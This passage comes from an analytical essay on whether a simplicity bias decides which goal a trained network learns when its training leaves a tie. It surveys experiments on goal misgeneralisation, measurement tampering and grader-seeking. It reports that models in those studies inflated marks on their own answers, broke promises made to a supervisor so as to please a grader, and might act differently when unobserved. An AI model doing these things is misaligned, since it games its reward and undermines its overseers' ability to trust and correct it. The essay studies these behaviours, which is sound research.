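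Likewise, any reversible recoding of the seven-input network's 128 input combinations would leave the listed probabilities unchanged but attach them to different functions. So a measured bias always belongs to an architecture together with an encoding. The unit also produced two rules that nobody had proposed, which together were more common than green. An observer who asks only whether green is more common than grue could therefore be confident of the answer and still be wrong about 2040.

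### A bias that designers can change

Even with the encoding fixed, different networks have different biases. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many architectures random weights and measured how complicated the resulting functions were, for example by how rapidly the output went up and down as the inputs changed. ReLU networks produced smooth, simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh or wave-like activation functions, the outputs became much more complicated as layers were added or weights grew. Connections that skip layers made every network's functions simpler, whereas letting units multiply one another's outputs made functions more complicated. The number of units in each layer made no difference.

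They found the same pattern in a language model. An untrained copy of GPT-2 produced fairly repetitive strings of tokens, and changing its activation function changed how repetitive they were. They also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. Its random functions looked like static, and it was practically useless as a learner.

In one of their experiments, each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and either the digit or the strength of the colour was enough to give the right answer. They then tested each network on images where only one of the two indicated the answer. Networks biased towards low complexity had relied on the colour. When the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a larger constant, which shifts the bias towards higher complexity, the networks learned the digit better, up to a point.

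Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, went further and used a computer search to find activation functions. They trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph from one of ten classes, where either half was enough to determine the correct label. An ordinary ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy was about 10%, or chance, when only the photograph indicated the label. One of the activation functions they found steered the same network towards the photographs, and another steered it towards the digits. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the simpler feature.

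These experiments bear on grue because, with colour and date as inputs, the grue rule is a sum modulo 2, and such sums are hard for ReLU networks. In the 2024 work, ReLU networks could fit the training data for the harder modular sums perfectly and still fail on new cases, while some networks with other activation functions succeeded. In the 2025 work, the search found a wave-like activation function that let a network learn modular addition about ten times faster. Neither work tests grue, but a designer who wanted a network that was good at arithmetic could easily choose one that is less biased against grue.

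A bias against sudden changes is not always desirable either. Real tabular data has many columns, such as the day of the week, where a small change in the input can go with a large change in the answer. On 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Teney, Jiang and colleagues closed the gap with learned activation functions, and got the best results when each column had its own function. Such a network can easily represent a rule like "do one thing before this date and another after it".

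### Inputs from cameras and from earlier training

A gem collector built from ordinary hardware has a camera that records the intensity of red, green and blue light. If it receives the date at all, it gets it from a clock. No sensor on the market detects grue directly, and as Scorzato points out, a grue sensor would need extra parts. The recoded input is therefore artificial for such a collector, and there is a good case for expecting green rather than grue.

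The diamond gets no such help, because the vault system's inputs are footage, which makes the picture of the diamond more directly available than the diamond itself. Earlier training on text and pictures may change that. A network that already has internal signals for both "diamond in the vault" and "diamond on the screen" can attach its new behaviour to either, and the effective encoding is then the set of signals it starts with.

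The size of those signals can determine which one the network uses. Suppose a unit has two inputs that always agree in training, and the signal for the diamond is 1 when it is on, while the signal for the picture is 3. The target is 1 when both are on and 0 when both are off. Starting from zero, gradient descent increases the picture's weight three times as fast as the diamond's, and it stops when the diamond's weight is 0.1 and the picture's is 0.3. The diamond then contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the output and the picture contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the picture, the output falls only to 0.9. If the sizes of the two signals were swapped, it would fall to 0.1. Both versions fit every training case exactly.

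A network trained on ordinary photographs can also learn concepts that match ours on normal data but differ from ours elsewhere. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects Goodman's puzzle with pictures that fool image classifiers. In the best-known example, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on altered images of this kind still did well on natural ones, and that removing the features people can't perceive made networks harder to fool but also less accurate. These results count against the view, held by many people, that such errors come from memorised noise.

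So those features carry real information about pandas. Quine's reassurance that evolution has fitted our sense of similarity to the world does not cover them, because our ancestors never saw them. Buckner leaves open whether they are genuine properties of things or artefacts of the method. Artefacts can also be useful for prediction, as lens flare in a photograph can. The distinction hardly matters to the diamond's owner. If a network recognises diamonds partly by an invisible texture, its concept can match the owner's until somebody prints that texture on a piece of card and the network classifies the card as a diamond.

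### Words of the network's own

An observer could recode the signals inside a network as well as its inputs, for example by replacing two signals, u and v, with their sum and difference. If the network only added signals and multiplied them by constants, the next layer's weights could undo this change and the output would stay the same. There would then be no more reason to treat one set of internal variables as the network's own than any other.

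Activation functions break that symmetry. If u = 1 and v = −1, applying a ReLU to them gives 1 and 0. Applying it instead to their sum and difference, 0 and 2, changes nothing, so converting back gives 1 and −1. The result therefore depends on which variables the network applies its activation function to, and researchers call those variables a *privileged basis*. The effect was visible in the networks for tabular data, where the boundaries between answers ran parallel to the columns because each column had its own activation function.

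This gives an observer a better starting point than English or Python, because the units come from the architecture rather than from a speaker's choices. But a unit may not stand for anything as tidy as "diamond". Recoding the input is also still a problem, because a network given "grue?" as an input might well devote a unit to grue.

### Goals measured in parameters

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "simple" that writers on AI often conflate. *Re-writing simplicity* is measured by the length of the program that results from translating a network's algorithm into an ordinary programming language, so it still depends on which language is chosen. *Parameter simplicity* is roughly how few of its parameters, or weights, the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith has no exact way to measure this, but prefers it because a network has a limited number of parameters during training.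 An algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other work, which should improve the network's performance.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save in a network with a trillion of them. If the network uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then they average at most a million parameters each, or a millionth of the network. This overstates the saving, because a capable network needs the concept whatever its goal, just as the vault system needs its world model. The goal only adds a pointer to the concept. A 50-bit pointer can pick out any of 2^50 concepts, and at one parameter per bit, it takes up one twenty-billionth of the network.

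The vault's two goals would differ by even less. One of Carlsmith's illustrations, offered with some scepticism, is an internal database in which simpler concepts have lower numbers. If "the camera shows the diamond" were number 15 and "the diamond is in the vault" were number 125,355, their addresses would take 4 and 17 binary digits, a difference of 13.

Whether 13 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If it favours simple goals because they free up parameters, 13 out of a trillion are negligible, and almost any other influence on training would outweigh them. If instead the network's prior halves the probability of a goal for every extra bit, as the counts of functions suggest, 13 bits favour the picture by about 8,000 to 1. However, the experiments measured whole functions in small networks rather than pointers to goals in large ones, and Carlsmith declines to assume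 that training selects goals in proportion to their simplicity.

Carlsmith gives two further reasons for doubt. The first is that a very strong preference for simple goals would make odd predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal available, a network trained to fetch gold coins should end up with that goal, even though its training had nothing to do with hydrogen. The second is that the usual explanation for why a simplicity bias helps doesn't extend to goals. The bias is supposed to help because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a network that predicts the weather benefits from it in finding the true pattern. A goal has no true pattern behind it in that sense, so the explanation gives no reason to expect goals to be simple.

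### Counting goals

Some writers count the possible goals instead of comparing their simplicity. *Scheming AIs* examines AI systems that behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. One argument for expecting such systems is that many different ulterior goals would motivate this behaviour, while far fewer goals would make a system behave well for the intended reasons. The general form of the argument, given in *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect Ys, we should expect an X.

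Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Among the functions that fit a training set, those that do badly on new cases vastly outnumber those that do well, but trained networks usually find ones that do well. The results from Mingard, Rees and colleagues are an example. Almost all of the 2^64 functions that fit their training data are close to useless on the remaining inputs, and a learner that gave them equal weight performed at chance, but the real networks did better.

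In discussion of the essay, even some defenders of the concern about scheming agreed that giving every goal equal weight is a bad model of training. But one critic objected that the comparison relies on hindsight. The critic argued that people worked for years to find methods that avoid overfitting (fitting the training data at the expense of new cases), and that a pessimist would have been right to expect trouble before that work.

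The random-weight experiments partly answer the critic, since an ordinary ReLU network has a strong bias towards simple functions without any special method. But results from Teney, Jiang and colleagues also give the critic some support. When they started their search from a ReLU and used standard image datasets, it produced something very close to an activation function already in wide use, and they conclude that researchers had found a well-suited design by trial and error. Trial and error requires a visible result. Researchers can see when a classifier mislabels new photographs, and they drop designs that do so. When two goals are tied, researchers can't see which one a design produces, so they don't know which designs to drop for having the wrong bias.

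Counting goals also depends on a choice of language. If every goal counts equally, the grue-like goals that switch somewhere in the first million gems outnumber the green goal a million to one, but weighting by program length gives each of them far less weight than the green goal. Saying that there are "more" goals of one kind means choosing a list and counting each entry equally, which is itself a prior. The defensible version counts the network's weight settings instead of goals, because those are what the workshop draws, and how many settings produce each goal has to be measured.

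### From a forecast to a goal

To predict what a particular network will do, an observer needs only that network's bias under the encoding its makers used, even if a network with another encoding would have generalised the other way. For prediction, this answers the sceptic about language, but it also makes simplicity redundant. If somebody has measured how often this architecture, trained on these data, takes late blue gems, the complexity of "grue" adds nothing to the forecast. Complexity is useful when such measurement is impossible, but estimating it again requires choosing a language.

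Measuring a function's probability is impossible in most of the cases that matter. Ten billion draws were enough to show the most common functions of a network with seven inputs, but too few to directly measure a probability of one in a trillion. A large system has too many functions even to list.

Even a perfect forecast would be limited to behaviour. The diamond's owner could learn from it whether the system will cover the lens with a photograph once it has the chance, which may be all the owner needs to know. But the forecast would not distinguish an unusual goal from an unusual belief, as with the medical AI whose choice of treatment depended on its world model. It also could not break a complete tie. The collector that loves green gems and the incompetent one that hates them compute the same function, so the counts give them one shared probability.

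Counting weight settings rather than functions doesn't help there either, at least in a tanh network. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of a unit's constant term and of every weight into and out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. A unit whose activation was high for green gems now has a low activation for them, and the reversed outgoing weights cancel the change. Random weights drawn symmetrically around zero produce the two versions equally often, so if one calls the first a love of green and the second a hatred of it, the network's own bias favors neither.

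## Which goal do trained agents learn when training leaves a tie?

Researchers can't list every function that a large network might learn, but they can train an agent on two tied goals and then observe it in situations where the goals call for different actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when the same policies are optimal for both. It shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective in other environments. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens and which goals agents tend to learn.

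*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The term does not cover an agent that gets stuck.

### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

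"Get to the end" could mean either going to the wall or moving right. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location, but "move right" fits the wall test better.

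The agent also had a second part, the *critic*, which learned to estimate future reward and helped train the part that chose the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. So two parts of the same agent resolved the tie differently in a single training run.

Some of their other agents preferred the wrong goal even when training counted slightly against it. In a maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner, the agents still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often.

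Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals whose features are "simpler or more favored by the inductive biases of the model", or goals that are rewarded more often. They did not measure the complexity of either goal in CoinRun, so whichever goal the agents learned could afterwards be called the simpler or favoured one. If the agents had gone for the coin, someone could have argued that the coin was the simpler goal because it is one small object that always looks the same, while the end of a level is a place that an agent has to find.

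### Shields, spheres and needless questions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) found the same kind of failure in other systems, including a language model that was not trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Intended goal | Rival goal | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short games in which monsters are nearly always present | Collect apples, and shields only while there are monsters | Always prefer shields | In longer games, the agent kept collecting many shields after the monsters had gone |
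| Finding the right order in which to visit coloured spheres, often beside an expert | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | The agent followed a partner that always chose a wrong order |
| Ten worked sums, each with two unknown values | Ask only for missing values | Ask at least one question, then answer | Given a sum with nothing missing, the model asked questions such as "What's 6?" |

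The shield agent's behaviour fell between the two goals. It took fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, but it still behaved very differently from an agent trained on longer games. Its training also contained some evidence against the rival goal, since the agent sometimes earned a reward for an apple and never for a shield.

The sphere agent's case bears on the vault because the agent could see its own reward. It kept following the bad partner even as the reward it observed fell. It was therefore pursuing a third goal, to follow its partner, which had coincided with both the intended outcome and high reward in training. An observer who had considered only an outcome goal and a reading goal would have missed this one.

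Shah and colleagues also discuss a language model that gave an informative answer to a harmful question. They call this only a possible example, because the people who rated its training answers may have preferred such answers. If so, training favoured the behaviour and left no tie to break. They acknowledge that their framework does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal, and they recommend studying inductive biases to make such predictions possible.

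### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. A natural explanation is that colour is simpler, because an agent can read it directly from each pixel but has to work out a shape from many pixels.

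Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. They first noticed that the original comparison was flawed because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. When they redrew the objects to stay visible, their first agent still preferred the yellow gem.

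They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each on 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green instead.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

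| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green grid. Suppose it learns to use the green one. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it sees only the gem and goes there, as if it cared about colour. Given a yellow gem and a green line, it sees both and can go for the line, as if it cared about shape. The agent uses the same method in both tests, even though its choices seem to reveal opposite preferences.

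Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the preference only partly to the encoding. When they offered the agents a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Some agents did not fit this explanation at all, including one that preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. In a further run of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

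This is the problem of the "green?" and "grue?" inputs in a real system. Nobody chose red, green and blue grids to favour a goal, and a camera that stored hue as a single number would have given the agents different ways to succeed. Simplicity might still explain why an agent relies on one grid rather than two, but it does not explain why one agent picks red and another green, which here depended on the random seed.

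### A measure that predicted preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape usually mattering more than colour. They trained 298 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They attribute the preference for shape to the known biases of convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images.

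Anyone who had explained the earlier result by saying that colour is simpler would now have to say that shape is. But Brown and Young did not stop at an explanation. They built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Each colour and shape has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features, and a table of fitted strengths, M, determines by how much. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross, the gains are in the proportions

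red : cross = (M_red,red + M_red,cross) : (M_cross,cross + M_red,cross).

The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red with itself, 8.9 for cross with itself and −0.4 for red with cross, so the gains are about 4.1 for red and 8.5 for cross. An agent trained on a red cross should then value crosses about twice as much as red things. For a red diamond, the same calculation gives 4.9 for red and 3.9 for diamond, so an agent trained on one should value colour more. The agent trained on a red cross did strongly prefer crosses, and the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things.

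With the strengths fitted to all the data, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs where preference was not close to even. In a stricter test, the strengths were fitted only to agents with one training goal, then used to predict the choices of agents with two. The average error was 0.185, against 0.378 for a forecast that treated every outcome as equally likely. The model could do this because agents keep some of the preferences they learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds.

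So a measure stated beforehand can predict how agents will resolve a tie, but that measure is not description length. "Red" and "cross" are equally short words, and Brown and Young estimated the strengths of 4.5 and 8.9 from the choices of similar agents, not from the number of bits in a program. They measured the learner's bias directly instead of deducing it from simplicity. The estimates cover only one network design, one training method and one kind of maze, and each agent had a single random seed. The many combinations of goals partly make up for the single seed, but the work of Ramanauskas and Şimşek gives a reason to want more seeds.

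### A diamond in a program

None of these mazes contains anything like the vault's camera. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer, with four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something is true. In one dataset, each text is a short Python program about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber take turns acting on the vault, and then three checks report the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether the word "Diamond" appears in its description.

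The researchers divided the programs into trusted ones, where the checks are always right, and untrusted ones, where all three checks may pass even though the diamond is gone. A classifier trained on the trusted programs can fit every example by learning either "the diamond is there" or "all the checks pass". The first resembles the direct translator, and the second is closer to the human simulator.

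To separate the two, Roger and colleagues compared pairs of untrusted programs, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which the checks pass even though it isn't, and measured how often the classifier gave the safe one the higher score. A classifier that followed the diamond would score close to 1, while one that followed only the checks would score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

On the diamond programs, four techniques did better than the simplest methods, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers. The most surprising result came from stories about an AI that has to make a profit and an auditor who checks whether it has. Some classifiers trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate false successes above real ones. Neither of the two obvious generalisations would produce this, so the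 classifiers must have relied on another feature that happened to match the right answer in the trusted stories.

Roger and colleagues expected in advance that simple training on the trusted examples would work when the truth is easier to compute than the combined result of the checks, and when the untrusted examples are not too different from the trusted ones. This is a simplicity prediction based on ease of computation instead of length. But they had no measure of how easy either quantity was for the network to compute, so the results could not confirm or refute the prediction.

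Roger and colleagues also hoped that to predict all three checks, a model would have to work out whether the diamond was there, much as a natural latent explains what separate observations share. They note that no simple test can confirm that a model does this. It seems least likely in the fourth collection, where the question is whether a program is correct and the measurements are the results of particular tests. A model can predict that a program will pass those tests without knowing whether it is correct in every other case. No technique clearly beat the simplest methods on this collection, though they attribute this mainly to the task's difficulty.

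Several of the better techniques used untrusted examples without access to the true answers. One looked for examples on which the checks contradicted each other, since something must have gone wrong there. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar benefit for an agent that kept learning in levels with displaced coins but received no reward there, and then generalised to pursuing the coin. Examples in which two goals diverge may help a learner even without any indication of which goal is intended.

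### The task or the grader

A language model trained with rewards may learn to aim for a high score from its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers, instead of what its developers intend. The two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

If a model can satisfy its grader more easily than it can do the task, training doesn't leave a tie between those two goals. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes models whose reward was determined by the marks they gave their own answers. In some tasks, their reward rose to about 0.95 while their accuracy stayed near 0.05. A theory stated beforehand predicted such inflated marks on the grounds that they would earn more reward, not that they were a simpler goal.

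Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test for models whose two possible goals still lead to the same behavior. They changed what a model believed about its grader by training it further on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while the company's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a task.

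A model that cared only about the leadership's wishes would keep the promise in the first case and be more willing to break it in the second, while a model that cared only about the grader would do the opposite. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. They ran about 300 trials per condition.

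| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found a similar trend in coding style, which has no moral weight. Across four versions of o3 and 14 kinds of task, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership or an invented European law as training progressed. Its choices between the other three changed much less. The increase was clear in some tasks and uncertain in others. In gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

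Højmark and colleagues had predicted the increase. They reasoned that tracking the grader earns a high reward under almost any scoring rule, so more training on rewards should strengthen it. This argument does not show that tracking the grader is simpler than doing what the developers intend. Either general goal could replace a separate goal for every task, and they did not compare the lengths of the two. The tie may also have been inexact. Wherever the grader rewarded something the developers did not want, training directly favoured following the grader, and a model could have learned to do so for that reason alone.

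Naturalness does not explain the result any better. Højmark and colleagues describe the user, the developer and the grader as natural abstractions, which any capable model has reason to represent. Their test depends on this, because documents about "the grader" have to connect with the model's own concept of it. But if all three concepts are natural, naturalness cannot explain why the late version favored one of them.

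### What would count as a prediction

Testing simplicity as a tiebreaker would require choosing a complexity measure and an encoding, calculating the complexity of both goals, and predicting which one the agents will learn before training them. It would also require some pairs in which the simpler goal is not the more visible or more rewarding one. None of these experiments does that. The closest is earlier work by Teney and colleagues on image classifiers, in which changing a network's measured bias changed which of two tied features it used. But those networks were not pursuing goals, and the researchers searched for some of the changes by checking which feature the network used.

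The agent experiments do not refute a simplicity bias either. Nobody has measured how simple the goals are in the learner's own internal terms, so a learner that favours short programs in those terms could still have produced every one of these results. The results do count against using everyday judgements of simplicity to forecast an agent's goal. A forecast based on the plausible judgement that colour is simpler than shape would have been wrong for most of Brown and Young's agents.

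### Ties that nobody can stage

The ties in all these experiments were untested, and the researchers could break them because they knew both goals and could build a case where the goals diverged. With such a tie, they can often correct the training too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training in which such cases are rare. If one level in a thousand separates the goals and each level is worth at most one point, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most a thousandth of a point on average, so ordinary training penalizes it only weakly. The paper proposes concentrating training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory this prevents the agent from learning the wrong goal, and in practice it makes that outcome less common.

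That remedy needs at least one correctly rewarded case in which the goals lead to different behavior. When no such case is available, researchers can only extrapolate from ties they have been able to test.

Experimenters could run a wider range of tests by changing an agent's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did. For example, they might persuade a copy of the gem collector that the year is 2041 and then show it a new blue gem. But the copy would have to accept the false date and act on it, and Højmark and colleagues' models often failed to recall the invented facts in some tasks. The result would also apply only to copies from the same training run, because a new random seed can produce a different goal, as the maze agents showed.

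Experiments cannot break a complete tie, such as the one between a CoinRun agent whose goal is to move right and an incompetent agent whose goal is to avoid moving right, since both behave the same way. Langosco and colleagues weight candidate goals by a prior to infer which one an agent is pursuing, but they acknowledge that a useful prior is generally hard to define.

Extrapolating from testable ties raises Goodman's riddle again. Suppose agents had followed the more prominent feature in a thousand tests. Those results would fit the rule "agents follow the more prominent feature", but they would also fit "agents follow the more prominent feature in ties that people can test, and the other feature elsewhere". The second rule seems contrived for the gem collector, because nothing in its training depends on which experiments people can stage. But it is not contrived for a system that tracks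 its grader, which would have a reason to behave differently when nobody can check.
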